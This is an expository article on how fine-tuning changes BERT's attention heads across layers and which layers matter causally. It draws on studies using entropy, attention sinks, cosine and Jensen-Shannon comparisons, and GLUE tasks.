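# How fine-tuning changes BERT's attention, layer by layer, and which layers matter causally

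## BERT, attention heads and fine-tuning

BERT (Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers) is a neural network that turns text into a list of vectors, one for each word or word fragment. Researchers at Google trained it on a large body of general text and released it in 2018. Anyone who wanted to use it for a particular task, such as judging whether a film review is favorable, could then fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on labelled examples of that task. This worked well enough that BERT became one of the most closely examined networks of its day. *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020) drew on more than 150 studies.

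Many of those studies looked at attention, the mechanism by which the vector for one word takes in information from the other words. They raise the questions of where in the network fine-tuning changes attention, and where disturbing attention changes the network's answers. These may be different places. A layer can change a great deal in ways that don't affect the output, and later layers can depend on one that fine-tuning barely changed. Most of the evidence on BERT dates from 2019 to 2021, but research on both questions continues. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) compares change with causal importance in fine-tuned language models, including GPT-2.

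### The network and its pretraining

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, described two sizes. BERT-base has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each, so 144 heads, and 110 million parameters. BERT-large has 24 layers of 16 heads, so 384 heads, and 340 million parameters. An attention head is one of the parallel units in a layer that set how much each token draws on every other token. Layer 1 is the layer nearest the input, and "lower" and "upper" mean nearer the input and nearer the output. (Some papers count from 0.)

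BERT reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. A special token, [CLS], starts every input, and another, [SEP], ends each sentence. Each token starts as a vector of 768 numbers in BERT-base and 1,024 in BERT-large. This vector is the sum of one vector for the token, one for its position and one for the sentence it belongs to. Each layer then updates every vector.

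BERT's pretraining used about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia and no human labels. In the main task, the training program selected 15 percent of the tokens at random, replaced 80 percent of those with a mask token and 10 percent with random tokens, and left the other 10 percent unchanged. BERT had to predict the original of each selected token from the context on both sides. In a second task, BERT had to predict from the final [CLS] vector whether the second passage of a pair followed the first in the source text.

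### From attention weights to a head's effect

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, set out the arithmetic of a head when they introduced the Transformer, the design that BERT uses. A head multiplies each token's incoming vector by three learned matrices. This gives the token a query, a key and a value, each a vector of 64 numbers in BERT. To find how much token *i* should draw on token *j*, the head takes the dot product of *i*'s query with *j*'s key and divides it by the square root of 64. A softmax then converts the scores for token *i* into positive weights that sum to 1:

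$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

Here *d* is 64, α is the attention weight and *o* is the weighted sum of the values. One head's attention weights for one input form an attention map, a table with a row for each token that receives information and a column for each token that supplies it.

Take the input "[CLS] dogs bark [SEP]" and the row for "bark", with invented dot products:

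| | [CLS] | dogs | bark | [SEP] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query of "bark" times key | 0 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Divided by 8 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential | 1.00 | 7.39 | 2.72 | 2.72 |
| Attention weight | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The exponentials add up to 13.83, and dividing each by that total gives the last line. In this head, "bark" places a little over half of its attention weight on "dogs". A head that weighted all four tokens equally would have 0.25 in every cell.

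It is tempting to stop there and take the weights as a measure of influence. But the weights only say in what proportions the head mixes the values, and the values themselves can be large or small. After the mixing, an output matrix projects the result back to the full width of the network. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, folded these steps together and wrote a head's contribution to token *i* as

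$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij} f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)W^O$$

where the two *W* matrices are the value and output matrices and *b* is a constant. What token *j* contributes is its weight times the transformed vector *f*. Suppose that *f* has length 1 for "dogs" and length 3 for "bark". The contributions then have lengths 0.53 and 0.59, and the token with the smaller weight contributes more. In pretrained BERT-base, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the length of *f* typically varied by about 22 percent around a head's average, and in the most variable head it ran from 0.96 to 12.66.

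Fine-tuning can change an attention map a lot where the transformed vectors are so short that the change has little effect. It can also alter the value and output matrices while leaving the map unchanged. The head then sends different information between the same tokens, which comparing attention maps before and after fine-tuning cannot reveal.

### The path around a head

The heads of a layer do not replace the vector that comes in. The layer adds their combined output to it, through what is known as a residual connection, and then rescales the sum:

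$$\text{output} = \text{LayerNorm}(x + \text{Attention}(x))$$

A feed-forward network follows, which processes each token's vector separately and has its own residual connection. Setting one head's output to zero removes one term from a sum, and the other heads still contribute theirs. Even with every head in a layer set to zero, the feed-forward network still receives the output of the layer below, as Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) point out about their own experiments in *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*.

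In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021) split each attention block's output vector into a part from other tokens and a part from the token itself, then compared their lengths. On Wikipedia text, the part from other tokens averaged about 19 percent in pretrained BERT-base and 15 percent in BERT-large. Using attention weights alone would have given 97 percent for BERT-base. The share ranged from about 1 percent to 61 percent depending on the token and the layer.

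Removing a single head should therefore often have little effect, but BERT still needs attention as a whole because it is the only step that moves information between tokens. If every head in every layer were zeroed, the final [CLS] vector would be identical for every input, and a classifier that relied on it would always return the same answer.

### Fine-tuning and the tasks

Fine-tuning BERT on a classification task starts from the pretrained parameters, adds a small output layer on top of the final [CLS] vector, and trains all the weights, old and new, on labelled examples. The new layer is a single matrix with one row per label, followed by a softmax. For a task with three labels, it adds 2,304 weights to BERT-base's 110 million.

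Fine-tuning is much shorter than pretraining. Devlin and colleagues fine-tuned BERT with three passes over each task's training data, in batches of 32, at learning rates between a fifth and a half of the peak rate in pretraining. That comes to about 37,000 updates on the largest of the tasks below and about 230 on the smallest, compared with a million in pretraining.

An attention head computes its map from the vectors that reach it. If fine-tuning alters layer 3, the inputs to layers 4 to 12 also shift, and a head in those layers can produce a different map even if its own matrices are unchanged. The attention change measured at a layer therefore includes the effects of changes in the layers below. In layer 12, a classifier on [CLS] uses only the [CLS] vector, so only the [CLS] row of each attention map can affect the answer. The other rows may change too, and an average over the whole map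 will include those changes even though they don't affect the answer on a classification task.

Most studies of fine-tuned BERT take their tasks from *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a benchmark assembled from existing English datasets. Seven of its tasks come up repeatedly in work on BERT's layers. Their sizes come from *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models* (Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues, 2020).

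| Task | What the model must predict | Training examples | Validation examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | Whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither | 392,702 | 9,815 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence from Wikipedia contains the answer to a question | 104,743 | 5,463 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence entails another (yes or no) | 2,490 | 277 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 3,668 | 408 |
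| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 363,846 | 40,430 |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,349 | 872 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 5,749 | 1,500 |

Scores are accuracies, except for STS-B, where they are correlations with human ratings. For the two paraphrase tasks, accuracy is sometimes accompanied by F1, a measure that balances misses against false alarms. Researchers usually report results on the validation examples, counted in the last column, because the test labels are not public. RTE has only 277 validation examples, so a difference of one percentage point is about three examples.

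SQuAD, which is not part of this benchmark, contains about 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages, and the model must mark the stretch of the passage that answers each question. Fine-tuning adds two vectors, one to score each token as the start of the answer and one to score it as the end. The output depends on every token's final vector, so on SQuAD the other rows of the top layer's attention maps can matter as well.

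### What "importance before fine-tuning" can mean

The causal importance of a head or layer is how much a specified score changes when one alters that component and lets the rest of the network respond. For a fine-tuned model, the obvious score is its accuracy or loss on the task. One can disable a head, for instance by flattening its attention weights or zeroing its output, or estimate the effect from a gradient.

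A pretrained model has no task accuracy to measure, because it has no classifier for the task. Attaching an untrained output layer would not help, since its weights are random and accuracy would be near chance whichever head was disabled. Devlin and colleagues also warn that the [CLS] vector is not a meaningful sentence representation before fine-tuning. To test which layers matter in a pretrained model, researchers must first specify what the layers should matter for, and they have done so in three ways.

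Some studies measure importance for predicting masked words, the task BERT was pretrained on. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, computed how strongly the masked-word loss responds to each attention weight. This gives a clear measurement of the pretrained network, but it is hard to compare with a measurement on the fine-tuned network because both the model and the score have changed. If a head drops in rank, it may be doing something different, or it may be doing the same thing but be less useful for the new task.

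The ranking of heads by importance for predicting masked words is at least related to their ranking by importance for a fine-tuned task. In *Why Can You Lay Off Heads?*, Chiang and Chen (2021) worked mainly with RoBERTa-large, a variant of BERT with 384 heads and an improved pretraining recipe. For each of four tasks, they found the set of heads that the fine-tuned model needed to keep 90 percent of its score. They then pruned the pretrained model by importance for masked words and counted how many of the needed heads survived. When the pruned model still had about 75 percent of its masked-word performance, it retained more than 90 percent of the needed heads. Fewer than half of all heads were left at that point, so the overlap was much greater than a random selection of the same size would be expected to produce. Many of the remaining heads, however, mattered for masked words but not for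 the task.

A second approach freezes the pretrained network and trains only a classifier on its vectors. Importance then means how much usable information about the task the vectors already hold. For some tasks, they hold nearly all of it. In finding names of people, places and organizations, Devlin and colleagues reached a validation F1 of 96.1 with frozen vectors from the top four layers, against 96.4 for full fine-tuning, though their classifier was a sizable two-layer network. Scoring each layer this way shows where information becomes easy to extract, but each layer computes its vectors from the output of the layers below, so the score doesn't isolate that layer's own contribution.

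The remaining option is to remove parts of the pretrained network, fine-tune what is left and measure its performance. Budhraja and colleagues zeroed randomly chosen heads before fine-tuning, and Sajjad and colleagues removed whole layers. The result shows how well the rest of the network can compensate for the loss during fine-tuning, so a head in constant use can still score low if other heads can learn to do the same work.

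In *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models*, Tamkin, Singh and colleagues (2020) ran the last two kinds of test on the same model and got very different results. They used BERT-base on SST-2, QNLI and CoLA (a test of whether a sentence is grammatical). With the network frozen, a simple classifier on the averaged vectors of any of the first six layers did hardly better than chance on any of the tasks. They then kept the pretrained parameters of the early layers, replaced those of all the layers above with random numbers, and fine-tuned the whole network. Its accuracy was well above that of a network with every layer randomized, so the lower layers helped the network learn a great deal even though a classifier could use little of what they held directly.

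The size of the gap depended on the amount of training data. With 500 labelled examples, the benefit of keeping each layer followed the frozen-network scores much more closely than with 5,000 or 50,000. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that a small dataset allows few updates before the network overfits, so it has to rely on the features it already has. If they are right, a layer's importance, as measured by damaging it and retraining the network, depends on both the pretrained layer and the dataset. A ranking of BERT's layers obtained on RTE may therefore not hold on MNLI, even though the two tasks are nearly the same.

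## What pretrained BERT attends to, layer by layer

Fine-tuning starts from attention heads that already show regular patterns. Clark and colleagues described those patterns for all 144 heads of BERT-base in 2019. They ran the network on 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia without masking any words. Each segment held two consecutive paragraphs, at most 128 tokens in all, with a [SEP] after each.

### Measuring breadth with entropy

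A head can spread its attention over the whole input or concentrate it on one or two tokens. Clark and colleagues measured the difference with entropy. In an input of *n* tokens, the entropy of token *i*'s row in the attention map is

$$H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} \ln \alpha_{ij}$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. It is zero if one token gets all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, ln *n* for *n* tokens, if every token gets the same weight. For example, one row of ten tokens might give each token a weight of 0.1, while another might give one token 0.91 and the other nine 0.01 each.

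$$H_{\text{uniform}} = -10\,(0.1 \ln 0.1) = 2.30$$

$$H_{\text{peaked}} = -0.91 \ln 0.91 - 9\,(0.01 \ln 0.01) = 0.09 + 0.41 = 0.50$$

Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally weighted tokens that would be just as spread out, which is 10 for the uniform row and about 1.6 for the peaked row. The maximum entropy grows with the length of the input (it is 4.85 nats for 128 tokens), so the entropy must be divided by ln *n* to compare inputs of different lengths. The result is 1 for the uniform row and 0.22 for the peaked one.

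Entropy does not depend on which tokens get the weight. The peaked row would have an entropy of 0.50 whether its weight of 0.91 went to the next word, the verb or [SEP].

### Broad heads and positional heads

Clark and colleagues found that some heads, especially in the lower layers, attend very broadly. These heads typically put at most 10 percent of their weight on any one word, which means an entropy of at least 2.30 nats. Their output is roughly an average over the whole sentence.

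Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, reached a similar result with a different measure. They counted how many tokens it takes to make up 90 percent of a row's attention weight, and sorted the heads of several pretrained BERT models into classes by the median count. Heads in the broadest class, which needed more than 64 tokens of a 128-token input, were abundant in the lower layers. The middle layers often had both heads that needed 17 to 64 tokens and heads that needed four or fewer. In the last layers, most heads needed 5 to 16.

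Other heads attend to a fixed position relative to the current token. In Clark and colleagues' data, nine heads put more than half of their weight, on average, on an immediate neighbor. Four attend mostly to the previous token, one each in layers 2, 4, 7 and 8. Five attend mostly to the next token, two in layer 2 and one each in layers 1, 3 and 6. Six of the nine are in the first four layers, and none is above layer 8.

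An attention head is broad if it spreads its weight over many tokens, and positional if the weight depends on where tokens are rather than what they are. A positional head can be narrow, such as one that always attends to the next token, or broad, such as one whose weight fades slowly with distance. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes broad positional heads with this slow fade in the first layer of models that, like BERT, add a position vector to each token's vector. These heads output a stable summary of the surrounding text.

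One layer can contain both narrow positional heads and broad ones because each head has its own query and key matrices. In layer 1, leaving aside normalization and constants, the vector for token *i* is *t<sub>i</sub>* + *p<sub>i</sub>*, where *p<sub>i</sub>* depends on its position and *t<sub>i</sub>* on the word and the sentence it belongs to. Before scaling, the head's score for tokens *i* and *j* is

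$$(t_i + p_i) M (t_j + p_j)^\top = t_i M t_j^\top + t_i M p_j^\top + p_i M t_j^\top + p_i M p_j^\top$$

where *M* is the query matrix times the transposed key matrix. The last term depends only on the two positions. If a head's *M* makes that term large whenever *j* comes right after *i*, and keeps the other terms small, the head attends to the next token in any text. If *M* makes all four terms small, the softmax gives every token about the same weight and the head is broad. Twelve heads have twelve different matrices, so they can do both on the same input.

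Position may also have a looser influence. *Telling BERT's full story* (2020) reports that heads in the first layers draw more on earlier tokens than on later ones, and that heads in higher layers do the reverse, in English, German and Arabic. The paper likens this to a person reading from left to right. The special tokens may also explain the pattern, since [CLS] always comes first, the final [SEP] always comes last, and BERT's attention shifts from [CLS] to [SEP] as the layers go up.

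### Where attention collects on special tokens

In Clark and colleagues' data, heads in the early layers attend to [CLS], heads in the middle layers to [SEP], and heads near the output to periods and commas. These tokens often receive more than half of a head's attention. In layers 6 to 10, [SEP] alone receives over half. If attention were spread evenly, two [SEP] tokens in a 128-token segment would receive 1.6 percent, so the actual share is more than 30 times as large.

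Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to [SEP] as a way of doing nothing when its usual function doesn't apply to a word. The head's weights must sum to 1, so the weight still has to go somewhere. In head 10 of layer 8, for example, direct objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to [SEP]. [SEP] doesn't appear to gather a summary of its paragraph for other heads to read. If it did, heads should attend broadly when they process [SEP], but they put more than 90 percent of its attention on [SEP] tokens. A test with gradients also supports Clark and colleagues' interpretation.

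Researchers now call tokens like these attention sinks. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) dealt mainly with the first tokens of GPT-style models but noted the same thing for [SEP] in most layers of BERT. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025), in *What are you sinking?*, measured how strongly attention concentrates on sinks in each layer. For BERT-base, their figure was 32 percent in layer 1, an average of 51 percent over layers 1 to 4, 72 percent over layers 6 to 10 and 77 percent in layer 12. (They count from 0, so their layer 11 is layer 12 here.)

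*Does RoBERTa Perform Better than BERT in Continual Learning* (2024) finds that in the first two layers of BERT and RoBERTa, tokens differ a good deal in how much attention weight they give the same sink. In higher layers, all tokens give it about the same weight.

### Heads that follow grammar

Low entropy can also mean that a head links a word to its grammatical partner. Clark and colleagues looked for such heads using newspaper text annotated with grammatical relations. They treated the word that got the most attention, excluding [CLS] and [SEP], as the head's prediction of the partner. They compared these predictions with a rule that always picks the word at a fixed distance, using the best distance for each relation.

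| Relation | Best head (layer-head) | Accuracy (%) | Fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article or other determiner to its noun | 8-11 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object to its verb | 8-10 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Passive auxiliary to its verb | 4-10 | 82.5 | 40.5 |
| Possessive to its noun | 7-6 | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Preposition to its object | 9-6 | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Particle to its verb ("give up") | 6-7 | 99.1 | 91.4 |
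| Noun to the noun it modifies | 4-10 | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All relations together | 7-6 | 34.5 | 26.3 |

How far a head beats a positional rule matters more than its accuracy. Head 6-7 has the highest score in the table, but a particle nearly always comes right after its verb, so a purely positional head would do almost as well. The head for direct objects beats a positional rule by much more. Rogers and colleagues point to a second 2019 study that also found heads for objects that beat a positional rule, although the two studies disagree about subjects and some modifiers.

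Clark and colleagues also tested whether heads link a mention of a person or thing to an earlier mention. Head 5-4 picked a correct earlier mention 65 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for matching the main word of each mention and 69 percent for a small rule-based system.

No single head covers grammar as a whole, as the last row of the table shows, but the heads do much better combined. A small classifier that used the attention weights of all heads together with standard word vectors found the right grammatical partner for 77 percent of words. A classifier that used word vectors and the distances between words, without BERT, reached 58 percent. With attention from a BERT whose layers above the input vectors had random weights, the classifier reached only 30 percent.

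Relations of meaning show up more weakly in BERT's attention. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, searched pretrained BERT for heads that link a word to the participants in the situation it describes, such as "agitated" to "he" in "He was becoming agitated". Across 473 short sentences, two of the 144 heads stood out, with an attention weight of about 0.2 on the linked pair.

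### Five types of attention map

Kovaleva and colleagues also sorted attention maps by their appearance, and later sections use their five types.

| Type | Appearance of the map | What the head attends to |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical | One or a few dark columns | Mainly [CLS] and [SEP], from every token |
| Diagonal | A line parallel to the diagonal | The previous or next token |
| Vertical and diagonal (mixed) | Both of these together | Special tokens and neighbors |
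| Block | Two squares along the diagonal | Tokens in the same sentence, in a two-sentence input |
| Heterogeneous | No fixed structure | Something that varies with the input |

They labelled about 400 maps by hand and trained an image classifier, with an F1 of 0.86, to label the rest. The hand-labelled maps came from fine-tuned models, but they found the same types when they inspected pretrained BERT.

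The five types don't include one for heads that attend evenly to the entire input. An even map would presumably count as heterogeneous, because that type covers everything the other four leave out, including the maps of heads that follow grammar. As Kovaleva and colleagues stress, even a large share of heterogeneous maps is therefore only an upper limit on the share of heads that do something linguistic.

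### Are the lower layers broad or positional?

This holds as a tendency. The evidence from entropy and from the neighbor heads supports it, and Rogers and colleagues cite a finding that information about word order in BERT-base's vectors declines from around layer 4. But only six of the 48 heads in layers 1 to 4 put most of their weight on a neighbor, and only some of the other 42 attend very broadly.

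Head 4-10 is a clear exception, because it links passive auxiliaries to their verbs twice as accurately as any fixed distance would. The early heads that attend to [CLS] don't fit well either, since they produce vertical maps. In models fine-tuned on STS-B and on RTE, Kovaleva and colleagues found two more exceptions, head 12 in layer 2 and head 1 in layer 4, which give high weight to words that appear in both sentences of a pair. Two separate rounds of fine-tuning are unlikely to have created the same function in the same two heads, so it probably dates from pretraining.

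These patterns also appear above the lower layers. Three of the nine neighbor heads are in layers 6 to 8, and layer 12 has broad attention. The [CLS] row is about as broad as the average row in most layers, but in layer 12 Clark and colleagues measured an entropy of 3.89 nats for [CLS], equal to an even spread over 49 tokens and at least 80 percent of the maximum. They attribute this to the pretraining task of judging whether two passages belong together, which requires [CLS] to gather information from the whole input.

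This is compatible with the narrower attention that Ramsauer and colleagues found in the last layers, and with the 77 percent that Ruscio and colleagues measured in layer 12, because [CLS] is only one of up to 128 rows in the attention map and has little effect on the average. But it is the only row of layer 12 that a classifier uses, and its attention is broad before fine-tuning.

There is less layer-by-layer evidence for other encoders. Tomihari and Sato (2025), in *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization*, computed the attention entropy of each layer, as a share of its maximum, in pretrained RoBERTa-base and in ViT, a Transformer for images. They conclude that RoBERTa's attention is less even than ViT's, but draw no conclusion about how RoBERTa's lower layers differ from its upper ones. Their figures are also averages over all the heads in a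 layer, which can hide the contrast between uniform and peaked heads. A layer with six uniform heads and six heads like the peaked row above would average 0.61, the same as a layer with twelve heads at 0.61 each.

Ruscio and colleagues report figures for XLM-RoBERTa-large, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa with 24 layers. As in BERT, concentration on sinks is lowest in the first layer, at 28 percent. It peaks at 85 percent in layer 22 and then falls to 44 percent in the last layer, where BERT-base has its maximum.

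The Transformer design alone does not make lower layers attend broadly. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) found that in image models trained on labelled pictures, some lower heads were very focused and most upper heads were broad, nearly the reverse of BERT's pattern. A model trained to fill in hidden parts of images, the closest visual counterpart to BERT's pretraining, had both focused and broad heads in every layer. Attention in recent language models still seems to start broad. *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026) measured entropy in three open models on 11 tasks and found that it dropped sharply over the first layers in all of them, then rose and fell twice more before the output.

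## How much attention changes in each layer

In 2019, Kovaleva and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning changes each of BERT-base's 144 attention heads by running the same text through the pretrained and fine-tuned networks and comparing the head's two attention maps. They fine-tuned a separate copy on each of seven GLUE tasks, with three passes over the training data, and averaged each head's similarity over up to 1,000 validation examples per task. The last two layers changed most on every task except QQP. They didn't explain this exception, but dataset size is unlikely to be the reason, since MNLI is slightly larger and follows the pattern.

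Fine-tuning raised BERT's scores by an average of 35.9 points. Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that the last two layers encode the task-specific features behind this gain, but their comparison can't show that, because fine-tuning trained all twelve layers and the gain could come from any of them. Without fine-tuning, BERT scored about what guessing would achieve (49.1 percent on SST-2 and 52.8 percent on QNLI), so much of the gain may come from giving the network a trained output layer.

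### What the distance measure picks up

Kovaleva and colleagues flattened each map into one long list of weights and computed the cosine similarity of the two lists:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

The result is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that never put weight in the same place. Because the formula squares the weights, large weights affect the result most. A row that puts all its weight on one token adds 1 to the sum under the square root, while a row spread evenly over 100 tokens adds 0.01. In a head with both kinds of row, the similarity depends almost entirely on the rows that concentrate their weight on a few tokens.

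The main alternative is Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two rows as probability distributions. Clark and colleagues had used it in 2019 to compare BERT's heads with each other, and found that heads in the same layer tend to be alike. For rows *P* and *Q* with average *R*, it is

$$D_{JS}(P \| Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j P_j \ln \frac{P_j}{R_j} + \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_j Q_j \ln \frac{Q_j}{R_j}, \qquad R = \tfrac{1}{2}(P + Q)$$

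It is 0 for identical rows and at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The two measures can disagree about which of two changes is larger. Take a row over four tokens, with [SEP] first, and two invented ways in which fine-tuning might change it:

| Row | Weights | Cosine similarity to the original | Jensen-Shannon divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention outside [SEP] concentrates on one token | 0.70, 0.28, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.065 |
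| Attention moves from [SEP] to the others equally | 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.046 |

The last row has changed more by cosine similarity, but the middle row has changed more by Jensen-Shannon divergence. More weight shifts in total in the last row (0.30 against 0.18), but two weights in the middle row fall to a tenth of their former size, and the divergence is sensitive to ratios.

In the middle row, the attention outside [SEP] was split among three tokens before fine-tuning, but 93 percent of it goes to a single token afterward. The cosine similarity of 0.96 barely reflects this change because the large weight on [SEP] stayed the same. Leaving out [SEP] and rescaling the other weights to sum to 1 lowers the cosine similarity to 0.62 and raises the divergence to 0.22.

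This affects comparisons between layers because attention to special tokens varies a lot with depth. In layers 6 to 10 of BERT-base, where [SEP] alone receives over half of the attention, cosine similarity could be high even if a head's attention to ordinary words changed. Layer 12 showed large changes even though it also attends heavily to special tokens.

*Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (Sun and Marasović, 2021) addresses a related problem, that part of an attention map may have no influence on the head's output. The output is the map times the matrix of values, *AV*. Each value has only 64 numbers, so when an input has more than 64 tokens, some changes to the weights always leave the output exactly the same. Sun and Marasović removed the part with no influence from each row of the map and called the rest effective attention. Its weights can be negative, so they are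 no longer proportions.

Sun and Marasović fine-tuned BERT-base on RTE, MRPC, QNLI, SST-2 and STS-B and repeated Kovaleva and colleagues' comparison with both raw attention and effective attention, which excludes the part of the attention map that cancels out. The last two layers changed most with either kind. Sun and Marasović regarded this as a check that effective attention behaves sensibly, but it also shows that fine-tuning's changes to the upper layers aren't confined to the part that cancels out.

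Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, reached the same conclusion with a more lenient test. They used Jensen-Shannon divergence to match each head with the most similar head in the layer being compared, then averaged over the layer. This measure would show no change if two heads in a layer had traded places. They also ran every network on the same newspaper text rather than on each task's inputs. After fine-tuning on MNLI, QNLI, QQP and SST-2, the top layers differed most from their pretrained versions, both in BERT and in XLNet, a Transformer with a different pretraining task. The bottom layers stayed similar even between networks fine-tuned on different tasks. Wu and colleagues don't mention QQP as an exception, so what Kovaleva and colleagues saw there may depend on the measure or the input text.

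### The curve in BERT-large

Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Learning Dynamics of BERT Fine-Tuning*, followed the change through the 24 layers of BERT-large. For each layer, they averaged the Jensen-Shannon divergence over all *N* validation examples, all *H* = 16 heads and all *W* tokens of each example:

$$\text{change in a layer} = \frac{1}{NH} \sum_{n,\,h} \frac{1}{W} \sum_{i} D_{JS}\big(P_{nhi} \,\|\, Q_{nhi}\big)$$

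Here *P<sub>nhi</sub>* is the fine-tuned network's attention row for token *i* of example *n* in head *h*, and *Q<sub>nhi</sub>* is the same row in the pretrained network. On SST-2, MRPC and MNLI, the curve stays low through the lower and middle layers and rises steeply in the last ones. Its values lie roughly between 0 and 0.3.

The average weights every head and token equally, so a moderate value for a layer could mean that all 16 heads changed a little or that a few changed completely. In the last layer, the average also includes the attention rows that the classifier doesn't use.

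Hao and colleagues also compared the vectors that each layer outputs. They measured distance with SVCCA, which is based on how well a linear transformation can line up one network's vectors with the other's. By this measure, fine-tuning changed the outputs of the middle layers as well as those of the last ones. The middle layers thus seem to process noticeably different vectors while distributing their attention much as before.

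A third kind of measure shows more change in the lower layers. Proskurina, Piontkovskaya and Artemova (2023), in *Can BERT eat RuCoLA?*, fine-tuned English and Russian versions of BERT-base to judge whether sentences are grammatical. They computed the same divergence as Hao and colleagues, then turned each attention map into a graph that links two tokens if the attention weight between them exceeds a threshold such as 0.1. They compared features of these graphs, such as the number of links, loops and separate clusters, before and after fine-tuning.

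In the Russian network, the distance between graphs rose steadily from the bottom layer to the top. In the English one, most of the noticeable change was in the last four layers. In both, the graph distances differed from the divergence, especially in the first six layers, where they reflected small changes that barely affected the divergence. For example, if a weight falls from 0.11 to 0.09, a link disappears from the graph although the row is almost the same. Whether that counts as a change in the lower layers depends on whether such small weights matter to the network, which neither measure shows. By every measure, the layers rank in a similar order, with more change towards the top, but the claim that lower layers hardly change depends partly on the choice of measure.

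### Tasks that label every word

All the tasks so far attach one label or score to the whole input, and their training signal enters the network only through the final [CLS] vector. Part-of-speech tagging labels every word as a noun, verb and so on, so its training signal enters through the vectors of all the words.

In *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base on part-of-speech tagging and on MRPC, and computed the cosine similarity between each head's flattened attention maps before and after. The lower layers barely changed on either task. The top layers changed more, and their change was larger for tagging than for MRPC. They had found the same difference in the word vectors, and suggested that it arises because only [CLS] enters the training objective on MRPC.

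Another possible explanation is the number of training updates. Training ran for at most five passes, with batches of 350 examples for MRPC and 150 for tagging. MRPC has only 3,668 training examples, so its network received at most about 55 updates. The tagging corpus is much larger, so its network had far more opportunity to change.

Zhao and colleagues' tests of the word vectors help to separate the two explanations because they included SST-2, which also relies on [CLS] but has 67,349 examples. In batches of 200, its network could receive almost 1,700 updates. The tests used classifiers trained to recognize 34 classes of meaning, such as person or food, from the pretrained vectors, and then applied to the fine-tuned networks. The classifiers lost less accuracy on the networks fine-tuned for SST-2 and MRPC than on those fine-tuned for tagging and named-entity recognition (finding names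 and labelling them by type). Too few updates can't explain the SST-2 result, so the difference between [CLS] tasks and word-level tasks is probably real, at least for the vectors. For attention maps, the evidence is one comparison between two very unequal training runs.

The same tests show that a large change need not mean a large loss of information. In the top layer of the tagging network, the old classifiers' F1 fell from 0.835 to 0.072, but new classifiers trained on the changed vectors reached 0.735, so fine-tuning had mostly rearranged the information in the vectors.

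In the doctoral thesis *DeformAr*, Younes (2025) fine-tuned English BERT and its Arabic counterpart, AraBERT, for named-entity recognition, then applied the cosine comparison and averaged each head's similarity over the test sentences. In both models, layers 1 to 5 stayed mostly the same and layers 9 to 12 changed most clearly. (Younes counts from 0, so these are layers 0 to 4 and 8 to 11 in the thesis.) The change was widespread in English BERT, where many heads in layers 10 to 12 fell below a similarity of 0.8. Fewer heads fell that far in AraBERT, and the change was concentrated in particular heads.

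Younes suggests that the English network's larger training set may explain the difference, or that the Arabic network may solve the task with simpler cues. The two networks also differ in their pretraining text and in how they split words into tokens, so the comparison can't show that language itself causes the difference. It does show that two networks of the same design can change in the same layers but spread the change quite differently across their heads.

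### Two runs on the same task

Fine-tuning can change the pretrained network in ways the task doesn't require, because training is partly random. A random seed determines the output layer's starting weights, the order of the examples, and which parts of the network dropout switches off during training. Hao and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of BERT-large on each dataset with the same settings but different seeds, and computed the divergence between the copies layer by layer.

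On MNLI and SST-2, the two copies had nearly the same attention in the lower and middle layers but differed in the last ones. On MRPC, they began to differ at about layer 10 (layer 9 in Hao and colleagues' numbering, which starts at 0). Attention in the upper layers therefore both changes most and varies most between runs. Both copies learned the same task from the same examples, so the differences between them can't be necessary for the task.

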